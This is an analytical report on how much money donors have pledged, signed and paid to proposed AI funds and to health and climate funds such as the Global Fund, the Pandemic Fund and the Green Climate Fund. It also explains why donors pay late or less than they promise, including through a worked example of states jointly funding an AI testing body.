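Governments did not agree to create the new fund. In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy, they asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options that took the advisory body's idea into account. In July 2025, he suggested that an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion could lift a group of the least-equipped countries one step up a five-level scale of AI capacity in two to four years. Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money, and the fund could close once it had met its goals.

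In February 2026, Guterres told the AI summit in New Delhi, "Our target is $3 billion" (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). This was the top of the earlier range. In the text of the speech published by the Daily Tribune (2026), he compared the sum to less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of a company with revenue above $300 billion. The comparison shows that somebody could afford the fund, but not that anybody had agreed to pay for it.

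*Objective 5.9*, the UN progress tracker's entry for this part of the Compact, marks a milestone due by 25 September 2025 as "Completed". That milestone was the submission of the Secretary-General's report and did not require any government to contribute, so the label could mislead a quick reader.

In June 2026, developing countries were still asking how to put the financing options into practice. At the briefing where Bengio asked for retreat money, Uruguay, speaking for the 134 countries of the Group of 77 and China, asked the Panel how governments could do this in a predictable and accessible way. Replying to several delegations at once, Bengio said the Panel does not make recommendations. That left the question for a donor or a finance ministry to answer.

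The fund was still only a proposal in November 2026, so governments could promise it money but could not sign a contribution agreement or pay into its account. That is why the ledger has "none" in three columns. Reporting this as a 0% conversion rate would wrongly suggest that donors had pledged $3 billion and kept the money. The $3 billion target is about 350 times the total that donors have paid into the Digital Cooperation Fund since 2023, so reaching it would require many new donors or much larger gifts from the present ones.

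### Announcements from Kigali, Paris and San Francisco

The $60 billion Africa AI fund makes up about 95% of the money in the ledger's first column. The Global AI Summit on Africa, held in Kigali in April 2025, resolved to create it. In a report three months later, the Secretary-General listed the fund among recent announcements and warned that many of them were still preliminary. He did not single it out as lacking a clear source of money, as he did others, but he named no contributors to it.

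Even if the whole sum arrived, it would fund AI development across only one continent. The Secretary-General's report pointed out that 48 vulnerable countries in other regions might still receive nothing from recent announcements. The same passage mentioned €200 billion of investment launched by the European Union. The ledger excludes that investment because it is meant to build up Europe's own AI industry. Including it would have made the total more than four times larger without adding any information about money for international bodies.

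Current AI is a foundation that governments, philanthropies and companies launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 to support AI in the public interest, a broader purpose than testing. Its founders announced $400 million at the launch and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The $400 million is more definite than the African or UN targets because it came with named backers. But a launch figure can combine cash, multi-year promises and in-kind support, and only later accounts could separate them.

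The smallest of these three announcements came from the network of national AI safety institutes. At its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, delegates pledged $11 million for research into safeguards against fraud and non-consensual deepfakes, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The money was not for testing whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks or escape human control.

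The $11 million is hard to trace because the network had no common fund for donors to pay into. Each donor would probably have paid researchers directly, and the payment would appear, if anywhere, in that donor's own spending records. The network might therefore be unable to prove that the money arrived, even if all of it did. Some of it could also have been money that a government already planned to spend on such research.

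### Unpaid or untraceable

The $3 billion for the Global Fund for AI is the only large sum here that is clearly unpaid. Asking donors to pay sooner would achieve nothing until governments create the fund and individual donors pledge shares of the money. The African fund may be in the same position, or it may have some signed agreements, and a list of contributors would show which is true.

The Panel has a different problem, because its donors have certainly given something but some amounts are unpublished. The secretariat could fill most of the gaps in the Panel's row with a single page listing four amounts and whether each was in cash or in kind. For the Digital Cooperation Fund, there is no breakdown by subject or statement of what UN organisations have spent.

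The Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office releases each fund's accounts by 31 May of the following year, so any 2026 payment from Japan or Spain to the Digital Cooperation Fund should be public by the end of May 2027. The accounts would not show payments made through other channels. The second Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, so delegates could discuss the Panel's first full annual report before they can see who paid for it.

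## How much of the money pledged to health and climate funds is paid and spent?

The AI bodies' accounts are too short and patchy to show whether donors keep large promises. Health and climate funds have collected pledges for longer and on a far larger scale, and several publish how much each donor has promised, committed in signed agreements and paid. Donors have a fairly good record of paying. In three large rounds whose payment periods are over, they paid 75%, 90% and nearly 100% of the money they originally announced. The funds take much longer to pass the money on. The Green Climate Fund has transferred to projects less than a third of what its donors have paid in.

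Each conversion rate in the table is the amount donors had paid divided by the total they had announced for that round, including pledges that a government later cancelled and the fund deleted from its list. The figures come from the Global Fund's *Annual Financial Report 2025* and *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment* (2026), the World Bank's *Pandemic Fund Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025) and the Green Climate Fund's pledge table for July 2026. Climate Funds Update is the source for the Green Climate Fund's totals before the fund removed American money from its list.

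| Fund and year of round | Date | Pledged | Signed | Paid | Conversion rate | Rate without the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund, 2022 | 31 Dec 2025 | 15.85 | 12.22 | 11.89 | 75% | 89% |
| Global Fund, 2025 | 31 Mar 2026 | 12.65 | 2.8 | 0.92 | 7% | – |
| Pandemic Fund, since 2022 | 30 June 2025 | 2.67 | 2.25 | 1.73 | 65% | 66% |
| Green Climate Fund, 2014 | 31 July 2026 | 10.3 | 9.31 | 9.31 | 90% | 100% |
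| Green Climate Fund, 2019 | 31 July 2026 | 9.87 | 9.87 | 9.85 | 99.8% | No US pledge |
| Green Climate Fund, 2023 | 31 July 2026 | 13.5 | 10.0 | 5.52 | 41% | 53% |

*$ billion, at each fund's own exchange rates for pledges. The Green Climate Fund's paid column includes promissory notes. Its pledges for 2019 and 2023 leave out the notional credits it awards for early payment.*

Two of these rates are low partly because the rounds are still running. The Global Fund's 2025 round covers 2026 to 2028, and the Green Climate Fund's third round runs to the end of 2027.

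### The Global Fund's missing quarter

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria supports health programmes in more than 100 countries and asks donors for money every three years. Its 2022 round drew pledges from 51 public and 32 private donors for 2023 to 2025. By the end of 2025, they had paid three quarters of the amount they had pledged.

The fund itself reports 86%, but it divides by "adjusted pledges", an internal figure that works out at about $13.8 billion and leaves out roughly $2 billion of announced money. A cautious figure makes sense for planning, because the fund has to tell countries how much they can expect, but using it here overstates how fully donors kept their word.

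The adjusted rates do help with comparisons over time, because the Global Fund also gives them for earlier rounds. By 31 March 2026, donors had paid 86% of their pledges for the 2022 round on this adjusted basis, compared with 92% at the same stage of the previous round and 95% in the one before that.

By December 2025, donors had paid 97% of the money covered by signed agreements, leaving about $0.3 billion outstanding. The other $3.6 billion of the gap was money for which the fund had no signed agreement.

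The United States pledged $6 billion and paid $3.1 billion, leaving a gap that accounts for 73% of the total shortfall. The other donors together paid 89% of their pledges. Germany, Canada, Norway and the Netherlands paid in full, while Britain paid 95%, Japan 87%, Sweden 79% and France 74%.

Eight African governments had paid nothing, but their pledges totaled only $35 million, less than 1% of the gap. Another donor paid half of its pledge, and the unpaid half was nearly a fifth of the round. The number of donors that pay is therefore a poor measure of the fund's position.

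The shortfall affected recipients before the round was over. The Global Fund had approved countries' allocations in November 2022, before most of the money had arrived. In May 2025, worried that donors would not pay, it started to cut grants already running. It cut $1.43 billion, or 11%, from country budgets, and had never before attempted a mid-cycle cut on that scale across all its grants. The fund says that the process "went remarkably smoothly" and that most countries protected their most critical work. This is the fund's assessment of its own budgeting and does not show how the cuts affected patients.

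### A smaller round in 2025

Donors pledged $11.34 billion at the next summit, in Johannesburg in November 2025, against a target of $18 billion, according to Devex's *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge*. Later announcements brought the total to $12.65 billion by the end of March 2026, still 20% less than in 2022.

Most of the large donors reduced their pledges. Germany cut its pledge from €1.2 billion to €1 billion, and Britain from £1 billion to £850 million. Japan, which had pledged $1.08 billion in 2022, pledged 81 billion yen, worth about $515 million at the exchange rate of July 2026. The European Commission's new pledge provides about 26.5% less per year than its previous one, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge*, since it offers €700 million over four years, compared with €715 million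 over three.

The 7% conversion rate for this round doesn't reflect badly on the donors, since only three months of the three-year period had passed. The fund finds the start encouraging. On its adjusted basis, donors had paid 8%, compared with 7% at the same stage of the 2022 round and 5% in the round before. But the 2022 round also started faster than its predecessor and has ended up further behind, so there is reason for caution.

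The United States pledged $4.6 billion to the new round, or 36% of the total, compared with 38% in the 2022 round. If it again paid only 52% of its pledge, the fund would be short by $2.2 billion, or about 17% of the round, even if every other donor paid in full.

### Gavi and the Pandemic Fund

Devex reported that pledges to Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poorer countries, fell about $2.9 billion short of its target in 2025 as the United States pulled out. Like the gap of more than $5 billion in the Global Fund's 2025 round, this is a gap between pledges and a target, so it does not lower a conversion rate. The effect on people who plan vaccination programmes is much the same as that of an unpaid pledge, except that they learn of it sooner and can plan for a smaller budget.

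A fund's conversion rate can rise from one round to the next even if donors pay no more. A donor that expects to pay less than before can repeat its old pledge and later fall short, or pledge less at the start. The smaller pledge gives a better conversion rate but brings in no more money.

The Pandemic Fund helps low- and middle-income countries prepare for outbreaks. It opened in September 2022, with the World Bank holding its money. A pledging event two years later brought its new pledges to $982 million, just under half of a $2 billion target, according to Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*. By 30 June 2025, donors had pledged a total of $2.67 billion and paid 65% of it.

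Leaving out the United States hardly changes that rate, because it had paid $700 million of its $1,117 million pledge, which is close to the average. But the remaining $417 million is the only money pledged to the fund without a signed agreement. The 27 other contributors had signed agreements for their full pledges.

They still had $523 million to pay under those agreements, and the European Commission owed 45% of it. The World Bank lists these sums as receivable and does not call them overdue, so they are probably instalments due later. This part of the fund's $940 million gap should shrink as payment dates arrive, but the rest, which is of similar size, needs a decision in Washington first.

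The Pandemic Fund (2026) reported that 28 countries and philanthropies had "committed" nearly $3 billion by March 2026. Nine months earlier, the same number of contributors had signed pledges totaling only $2.25 billion, so the higher figure may well include unsigned pledges.

### The Green Climate Fund's three rounds

Donors pledged about $10.3 billion to the Green Climate Fund in its first round, in 2014, but the fund's latest table lists only $9.32 billion in pledges from that round. The United States left $1 billion of its pledge unpaid, and the table now gives its pledge as the $2 billion it paid. This makes the round look almost fully paid, with only $11 million outstanding, from Colombia and Peru.

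Donors paid all but €20 million of their pledges to the second round, held in 2019, and Italy had pledged the unpaid amount. This was the only one of the three rounds without an American pledge.

The United States pledged about $3 billion for the third round, in 2023, and paid none of it. The Trump administration withdrew $4 billion in pledges in 2025, according to Gabbatiss (2026) in *UK no longer top UN Green Climate Fund donor*. That total matches the $1 billion unpaid from the first round plus the $3 billion unpaid from the third. In January 2026 the United States left the fund and gave up its board seat, according to the Green Climate Fund (2026).

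In May 2026 Britain also cut its pledge, from £1,623 million to £815 million. The following division of the third round uses both countries' original pledges.

| Part of the original pledges | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by 31 July 2026 | 5.5 | 41% |
| Signed, payment still to come | 3.5 | 26% |
| Not yet signed | 0.5 | 4% |
| Cancelled by Britain | 1.0 | 7% |
| Cancelled by the United States | 3.0 | 22% |

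Only the second line can be explained by timing. By July 2026, Germany had paid exactly half of its €2 billion and Japan exactly half of its 165 billion yen, as would be expected of donors paying in four equal yearly instalments from 2024 to 2027. Italy had paid nothing, but it signed its agreement only in 2026. South Korea had paid $70 million of $300 million and may have agreed to make larger payments later. The table gives no due dates, so some donors may be late.

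Part of the signed $3.5 billion is also not guaranteed, because Denmark, Finland and Norway made their contributions subject to approval by their parliaments. Together, the three countries had about $258 million left to pay.

If every remaining donor pays in full, including France and Canada, which account for the pledged money not yet covered by signed agreements, the round will collect about 70% of the original pledges. The fund's own table would show nearly 100%, because the fund has already removed the American pledge and will replace the British figure once the two sides have amended their agreement, according to the Green Climate Fund's *Status of the GCF resources, portfolio and pipeline* (2026), a paper for its board.

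Britain had already paid £655 million when that table came out, so it owes only another £160 million under its reduced pledge. The GCF Observer Network's *Intervention on Status of GCF Resources, Portfolio, and Pipeline* (2026), a statement by civil society groups, indigenous peoples and local communities, objected that no fund policy provides for a donor to reduce its pledge. According to the board paper, however, the fund could keep approving projects in 2026. The fund's executive director, Mafalda Duarte, wrote in an email to the board that the cut was "expected to have a material impact on the delivery" of projects, according to a Financial Times report cited by Gabbatiss. Both statements can be true, because the fund approves projects with money it has already received, and a missing instalment would affect it later.

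Exchange rate changes have cost the fund more than Britain has. Up to 31 March 2026, the fund had received contributions worth $24.5 billion at the exchange rates it had fixed for each pledging conference, but $23.1 billion in actual dollars. The $1.4 billion difference does not appear in any donor's pledge conversion rate, because each donor had paid what it promised in its own currency.

### Loss and damage

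The Fund for responding to Loss and Damage, meant to help developing countries cope with harm from climate change, is younger and far smaller. Donors first pledged money to it in Dubai in 2023. Pendo Insights' *The Loss & Damage Fund* (2026), a newsletter, gives a total of $822 million.

The amount paid is much less clear. Down To Earth's *Global loss and damage fund may dry up by 2027* reports an open letter in which more than 200 organisations warned that the fund could run out of money by 2027. The article puts the money the fund holds at 0.1% of the $400 billion needed each year, which would be about $400 million, or half of the pledges. Because that percentage is rounded, the actual amount could be anywhere from $200 million to $600 million, a range too wide to give a conversion rate that can usefully be compared with the others.

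The Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage's *Status of resources* (2025) records cash from Australia, Canada, Ireland, Portugal and South Korea, but future receipts look small. The Third World Network reports that a board meeting in July 2026 discussed a forecast of about $48 million for 2026, $55 million for 2027 and $26 million for 2028. It also reports complaints at the meeting that payment was lagging three years after Dubai. Even if the fund already had $600 million, the forecast $129 million would bring it to only $729 million, well below the $822 million pledged, which suggests that some of the pledges had no payment date.

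The Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage (2025) reports that its board has set aside $250 million for a first set of projects in 2025 and 2026. The expected receipts for all three years would cover about half of a second set that size. Schalatek (2026) warned that the start-up phase could use up most of the fund's resources, because its first formal replenishment would begin in 2027 at the earliest.

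None of the money had reached a vulnerable country by April 2026, according to the newsletter Pendo Insights. This is weaker evidence than a trustee's accounts, but if it is right, the fund was short of future income while it still hadn't paid out the money it held.

### How long paid money waits

The share of paid money that has reached projects differs between funds even more than conversion rates do.

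| Fund | Paid in by donors | Approved for projects | Passed on to projects | Passed on, as share of paid in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Climate Fund, to spring 2026 | 23.1 | 20.2 | 6.6 | 29% |
| Pandemic Fund, to June 2025 | 1.73 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 13% |
| Global Fund, 2023 to 2025 only | 13.6 | – | 14.0 | 103% |

*$ billion. The Green Climate Fund's payments are as of 31 March 2026 and include promissory notes; its other figures are as of 30 April.*

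The Global Fund paid out more than it took in over the three years, using money from earlier rounds. The other two funds are newer and have large balances, which they hold for different reasons.

At the Pandemic Fund, the longest wait came before approval. Donors had paid $1.28 billion by 30 June 2024, according to the World Bank (2024). A year later, the fund had transferred a total of $286 million, including fees and running costs. So even if it spent the oldest money first, more than three quarters of the money paid in by mid-2024 was still in the fund a year later. Approved money moved faster, as the $286 million equals 78% of everything the board had approved by mid-2024.

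Countries asked the fund for more than six times the money available. Of the funding decisions the board had made by June 2025, 60% came in the previous twelve months, and by March 2026 grants had reached $1.4 billion. The fund had therefore only recently started to approve grants in volume at the time of the 13% figure in the table, and that share should have risen since.

The Green Climate Fund has the opposite pattern. It has approved projects worth most of the money it has received, but recipients have drawn only a third of the approved amount. Twelve years after the 2014 conference, the fund has paid out $6.6 billion, which is less than donors paid into its first round alone.

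The Green Climate Fund expects to disburse about $1.1 billion in 2026. At that pace, and with no new approvals, it would take about twelve years to pay out the $13.6 billion it has approved but not yet transferred. Climate projects such as irrigation or power grids take years to build, but the fund admits that its disbursements have fallen short of its own projections.

The Green Climate Fund (GCF) attributes a significant share of the delay to factors outside its and its partners' control, such as political instability and slow approvals by central banks and governments. The organisations that run the projects also have trouble with procurement and staffing. The fund accepts some of the blame, because its board has approved projects that were not ready to start and disbursement schedules that were too optimistic. The GCF Observer Network says that private-sector programmes promise to attract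 unrealistic amounts of outside money, which delays the agreements the fund must sign before it can pay them.

Small grants for preparation are paid out much faster than money for projects. The Green Climate Fund had disbursed 71% of the $751 million it had approved to help countries prepare to use climate finance, and 78% of its money for preparing project proposals. These grants pay mostly for experts and planning. Money for testing AI models would go largely to staff and computing power, so it might be paid out more like these grants than like funding for a power grid.

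The funds earn interest on money they have received but not yet spent. The cash that the World Bank holds for the Green Climate Fund earned $632.5 million in 2025, according to the fund's *2025 Financial Statements* (2026). That is more than half of what the fund expects to disburse to projects in 2026. The Pandemic Fund had earned $169 million by June 2025, equal to three quarters of what it had transferred to projects.

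### Cash first, or grants first

On 31 March 2026 the Green Climate Fund had $17.3 billion in cash and promissory notes, but only $1.4 billion of it was available for new projects. The fund must hold cash or notes for the full value of a project before the board can approve it, so late payment by donors limits new approvals even when the fund's balance is large.

The Global Fund, by contrast, counts adjusted pledges and signed agreements among its resources, alongside the cash it holds, and tells countries what to expect before donors have paid. This gets money to health programmes sooner, but when pledges went unpaid, the fund had to take back part of what it had awarded. The Green Climate Fund lost about 30% of the pledges for its third round because of two governments, but could still tell its board that approvals would continue. The Global Fund's approach shortens the wait for recipients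 but risks taking back money they were counting on. A testing laboratory with permanent staff would probably find that risk harder to bear than a longer wait.

Money that a fund has disbursed may still be unspent. The Pandemic Fund transfers its grants to international organisations, which then have to spend the money or pass it on. The World Health Organization accounts for almost half of the approved project money. The Global Fund tracks how much its grant recipients spend. By 30 June 2025, recipients of its current grants had spent $3.4 billion, or 68%, of the $5.0 billion they had budgeted up to that date. That was below the fund's 80% target, but about the same as at that point in earlier cycles. For the previous cycle's grants, the figure had reached 92%. Recipients spend most of the money in the end, and a mid-cycle figure understates the share they will spend.

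The Pandemic Fund says its grants have unlocked over $10 billion in additional financing from governments and international lenders, but most of this is also better understood as pledges. The Fund reports that by mid-2025, lenders and other international partners had disbursed 45% of what they had promised for the first two rounds of grants, and the recipient countries 21.5%.

### One donor in four dollars

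Across five of the six rounds in the first table, donors have cancelled, not signed, or failed to pay by the end of the payment period about $9.9 billion of the $52.2 billion pledged, or 19%. The $9.9 billion doesn't include instalments that donors have signed for and that may still arrive on time. Both figures exclude the Global Fund's 2025 round, which has barely begun.

The United States made 25% of the pledges in those rounds and is responsible for 74% of the missing money. It has failed to pay, cancelled or not signed for $7.3 billion of the $13.1 billion it pledged. All other donors combined are missing only 7% of what they pledged. Britain and France account for roughly three quarters of that 7%, mainly because Britain cut its contribution to the Green Climate Fund, while France has not signed its loan to that fund and left money unpaid at the Global Fund.

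The total depends on a few judgements. The American $417 million for the Pandemic Fund and the French loan might still arrive, and not counting them as missing would lower the missing share to 17% but hardly change the concentration.

The share of pledges that the Green Climate Fund loses varies widely between rounds because it depends so much on whether one or two large donors pay. Planning to lose the average, about a fifth, would not have worked well in any round. The fund lost 0.2% of its 2019 pledges, so a reserve of a fifth would have withheld almost $2 billion from projects unnecessarily. In the 2023 round, two governments have already cancelled 30% of the pledges, which is more than the reserve would have covered. A fund also could not have relied on others to fill the gap in 2025, when the United States cut its support for both the Green Climate Fund and Gavi.

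## Why do donors pay less, or later, than they pledge?

Three governments, above all the United States, account for most of the money missing from the health and climate funds. Donors usually pay less or later than they pledged because a parliament refuses the money, a new government drops its predecessor's promise, a condition goes unmet, a currency falls, or officials take years to sign an agreement. Some pledges contained little new money to begin with. Governments also know that they will get much of the benefit of an international fund even if others pay for it.

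### What each cause looks like in the accounts

Legislatures usually vote money one year at a time, while pledges often cover three or four years. After the 2008 financial crisis, parliaments made deep cuts to aid budgets, forcing development agencies to withdraw pledges, according to AidData, a research group. In a payment table, such cuts appear as instalments that arrive on time for a year or two and then shrink at the start of a financial year. The donor often cuts payments to several funds at once because its whole aid budget has shrunk. A blank entry does not always mean that a donor has broken its pledge. The European Commission's *Supporting Syria and the Region* (2025) says the Commission pledged €560 million in grants for Syria and its neighbours for 2025 and beyond, but had nothing to report by December 2024 because its yearly budget still needed approval.

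Payments usually fall more abruptly after a change of government. The new leaders soon stop paying into several unrelated funds, while other donors continue to pay. In 2025, for example, the United States cut its funding for the Green Climate Fund and Gavi. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, warns that AI agreements face the same problem because new leaders often put competitiveness ahead of cooperation.

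Donors may also hold money back until somebody else meets a condition. After the Taliban took over Afghanistan, the World Bank put health, education and farming projects on hold, and its officials said the projects would run only once women and girls had equal access, Devex reported. When donors withhold money over a condition, several stop paying for the same recipient at about the same time but keep paying for others.

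A donor may also pay less than its maximum pledge because of a matching clause. Suppose a government promises $1 for every $2 that others give, up to $100 million. If the others give $120 million instead of $200 million, the government owes only $60 million. Once it pays that, it has kept its promise, but a table that lists its pledge as $100 million would show it $40 million short.

Analysts can easily check the effect of exchange rates by recalculating contributions in the donor's own currency. Britain gave Yemen £87 million in 2021 and £88 million in 2022, but the dollar value fell from $123.2 million to $117.8 million, according to Devex (2022).

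Slow signing lowers the signed total but has little effect on the share of signed money that donors then pay. Donors in one survey blamed administrative problems in their own countries for 29% of delayed or lost disbursements, according to The Economist's *Promises, promises*. Paperwork can also delay payment after signing. *Analysis of Deviations and Delays in Aid Disbursements* (Odedokun, 2003) describes a 1999 British parliamentary inquiry into European Commission aid. Over five years, the average delay in paying out committed money had grown from 3 years to 4.5. The director of a local organisation in Karachi borrowed against her home to pay her staff while she waited for the money.

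A government that pledges money it had already budgeted can report full payment within weeks, although its total spending on the subject has not risen. This relabelling makes the donor look better than it is, and it is hard to detect. At the Syria conference of May 2024, for example, donors pledged €3.85 billion in grants for 2024, and by December they had "contributed" 128% of that. Germany had contributed 252% of its pledge, and the United States had contributed exactly the €546,833,709 it pledged. The exact match could mean that the United States pledged money it had already allocated, or that it simply reported its pledge as met. Only a comparison of its total spending before and after the pledge could show whether the money was new.

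The European Commission report's 128% also includes money that donors have committed or contracted but not yet disbursed. Disbursements alone came to €2.79 billion, or 73% of the pledge.

### Easy to announce and cheap to break

Ministers get publicity as soon as they announce a pledge, but the finance ministry has to pay it in later years, sometimes under another party's government. In the blog post *About the Syrian donors´meeting*, Angelo (2016) complained that foreign ministers announce sums they have never discussed with their finance ministers. That is one observer's impression, but the parliamentary inquiry into European aid similarly thought the basic mistake was "to allocate excessive funds in the first place for predominantly political reasons".

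Donors face little penalty for breaking a pledge. Fund managers don't want to embarrass a government that they will soon ask for more money. When Helen Clark headed the UN Development Programme, the reporter Matthew Russell Lee asked her how it would make sure that donors paid what they had just pledged. By Lee's account, she said the programme would contact them. Lee told the news agency IPS that the programme did not seem to have any way of reporting who had paid.

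Publicity might do little to increase payments. *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested a review process like the one in the Paris climate agreement. The process was more likely to change people's targets and pledges than their contributions, and any increase in contributions was small. Governments could respond more strongly because, unlike players in a laboratory, they face voters and journalists, but the result is still a reason not to rely on scrutiny of pledges alone.

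### A game with five states

Even a government with a reliable parliament and a stable currency has a reason to pay too little. Suppose one large state and four small ones can pay into a joint body that tests AI models. All five benefit whether or not they pay, because everyone can take precautions once the body finds and publishes a flaw. The next table shows the value of each additional $10 million in the body's yearly budget.

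| Part of the budget | Worth to the large state | Worth to each small state | Worth to all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 14 | 4 | 30 |
| Second 10 | 9 | 3 | 21 |
| Third 10 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| Fourth 10 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

*Invented example, $ million a year. Value rises evenly within each 10.*

Acting alone, the large state pays for the first $10 million, which is worth $14 million to it, but not for a second $10 million, which would be worth only $9 million to it. The small states pay nothing, because even the first $10 million is worth only $4 million to each of them. But the third $10 million is worth $14 million to the five states together, so as a group they would do best with a budget of $30 million.

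A binding agreement could get them there. One possible split has the large state paying $14 million and each small state $4 million.

| | Large state pays | Each small state pays | Budget | Large state's net gain | Each small state's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Binding agreement | 14 | 4 | 30 | 15 | 5 |

*$ million a year.*

Every state is better off under the agreement, but each is tempted to break it because it would save more than it lost if the others kept paying. If one small state keeps its $4 million, the budget falls to $26 million and that state loses only $0.8 million of benefit. If the large state pays nothing, it saves $14 million and loses $9.6 million of benefit. If nothing binds the states to pay, the budget falls back to $10 million.

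*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors that gain enough from a shared benefit to provide it whatever others do. The large state in the example gains that much, so the body gets some money even without an agreement.

### Where thresholds and matching fail

Suppose the agreement takes effect only if payments reach $30 million. If they fall short, everyone gets a refund and the large state goes back to paying $10 million alone. A small state that withholds its $4 million now gains a net $4 million instead of $5 million, so it pays. The large state pays too, because withholding would cut its net gain from $15 million to $4 million.

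The rule works only if each state expects the others to pay. If a small state thinks they will stay out, it has no reason to go first, because its own $4 million cannot reach the threshold. The states also have to agree on shares. In *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026), pairs of people played a recycling game in which each had 56 items and the pair had to recycle 84. If one recycled all 56, the other could stop at 28, and neither could gain by recycling a different number. In the five-state game, the large state's share could be anywhere from $10 million to $25 million without leaving any state worse off than before, so the states could argue for years over that $15 million difference.

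Uncertainty about how much money is needed does more damage. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews laboratory experiments in which groups had to raise enough money to prevent a disaster. Groups coordinated well when they knew the threshold, meaning the amount required. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know it, although they still did better than groups with no threshold at all. The founders of a testing body can name a sum, but they cannot show that it would pay for enough testing to prevent a disaster.

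The threat to send the money back is also hard to believe. If payments reached $26 million, every state that had paid would gain more from starting work than from taking a refund. The state that had not paid would still get $8.2 million of benefit. A small state that foresees this will withhold its payment.

Matching has a different weakness. Suppose the large state promises to add a fixed amount for every dollar the small states contribute, and pays nothing else.

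| Added per $1 | Small states pay in total | Large state pays | Budget | Large state's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $2 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10 | 7.3 |
| $3 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 8 |
| $5 | 5 | 25 | 30 | 4 |

*$ million a year, except the first column.*

A small state won't contribute under a one-for-one match, because the $2 of testing it gets for $1 is worth at most 80 cents to it. Under a two-for-one match, the small states contribute, but the body does no more testing than the large state would have bought alone. Three for one is the best of these offers for the large state, but it leaves the budget $10 million short of the best joint outcome. It also means that the body loses $4 for each dollar a small state fails to pay, because it loses the $3 match as well.

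### What researchers have measured

Most research on whether donors keep their promises concerns aid, and much of it covers only signed commitments. Those studies omit pledges that never became signed agreements, which account for most of the Global Fund's shortfall.

Odedokun found that disbursements by 22 rich donors from 1970 to 2000 came to 86% of the dollars they committed. Annual ratios averaged 80% for Japan, 92% for the United States and 104% for Norway. A ratio can exceed 100% because a donor can pay off old commitments in a year when it makes few new ones. In Odedokun's regressions, governments with more checks and balances disbursed a smaller share of their commitments. The effect was small, less than two percentage points for each extra player able to block a decision, and clear on only one of two measures. Donors that gave more of their aid as grants also disbursed a smaller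 share, perhaps because a loan is a firmer contract. Because the method compares money committed and disbursed over the same two years, a donor whose commitments are rising fast looks unreliable even if it later pays in full.

Researchers disagree about how useful a commitment is to the recipient. Bulír and Hamann (2001) found that commitments carried little or no information about later disbursements. *Promises kept, promises broken?* (Hudson, 2013) found that donors on average met almost all their commitments within two years, and most of them immediately, though infrastructure took much longer. These findings could both be right, because a donor can pay in full within two years without the recipient knowing in advance which quarter the money will arrive. Bulír and Hamann's finding is the more worrying one for a laboratory that has to pay its staff every month.

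The recipient's circumstances matter too. *Factors associated with the disbursements of development assistance for health* (Moitra, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) covers more than 1,000 country-years of health aid from 2002 to 2017.

- A country that scored 10 points better on a 100-point corruption index received 2 to 3 percentage points more of the money committed to it.
- Where administration took more than 15% of the aid, the share disbursed was 6 points lower.
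- Where more than a quarter of the aid bypassed government systems, the share was 12 points higher, in a dataset that records what countries spent.

These are associations. Donors may, for example, choose to bypass the government on projects that were already likely to move fast.

The closest study of pledges, Nor's *Investigating donor fulfillment in global climate finance*, uses 522 records of pledges and deposits from 2003 to 2023. On average, 87% of each pledge was paid, and EU members did about 3 percentage points better than others. That average weights all pledges equally, whatever their size, so it is a poor guide to the share of all pledged money that arrived. The study's statistics cannot support Nor's suggestion that donors promise too much. Nor reports that larger pledges go with lower fulfilment, but the model holds the amount deposited constant, so a larger pledge automatically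 lowers the share paid.

Donors seem less reliable in paying pledges made after disasters and wars. At three recovery conferences between 2007 and 2014, rich countries promised $16.4 billion, of which they had paid $7.7 billion, or 47%, when Oxfam added up the figures. Of 47 donors to Haiti after its 2010 earthquake, 11 had delivered nothing. Oxfam was campaigning for faster payment, and its total does not separate late payments from money that never arrived. Records are also poor. Development Initiatives, which tracks aid, warned after an earlier Syria conference that slow reporting might exaggerate the shortfall. For the Ebola outbreaks, *A systematic examination of international funding flows for Ebola virus and Zika* found $2.5 billion to $3.2 billion of disbursements in databases and at least twice as much in published documents. An error of that size could hide most of the shortfalls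 described here, or make them appear when the money had been paid.

None of these studies measures relabelling. A donor that pledged only old money would count as perfectly reliable in all of them.

### Which causes should matter more for AI?

Some causes of late or incomplete payment should matter less for AI safety institutions. If most of the money went to a few laboratories in rich countries, corruption and weak administration would delay little of it. The laboratories would spend it within a year or two, so exchange rates would have less time to move. Cost is also a poor excuse for not paying, because the sums are tiny compared with aid budgets.

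But small budgets have few defenders. Odedokun found that donors disbursed more of their commitments when recipients had to spend the aid on goods from the donor's own country, and thought this was because exporters lobbied for the money's release. Cloud computing companies might do the same for an AI testing body that bought their services, though the developers whose models it tests might well lobby against it.

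Relabelling existing spending as a contribution should be easier with AI than with vaccines. A government could count its own institute's budget, or research grants it already planned, towards international testing. Donors may also be slow to sign at first, because a new body has no standard funding agreement and its members would have to settle who sees secret results.

The largest difference from health funding is that some AI safety donors may lose from good testing, whereas health donors rarely have a comparable reason to want a vaccine programme to fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that countries may have to choose between advancing their own AI industry and adopting safety measures that slow it, particularly if they think others are not adopting comparable measures. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an AI race with China already holds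 back regulation in the United States and reduces international initiatives to unenforceable statements of principle.

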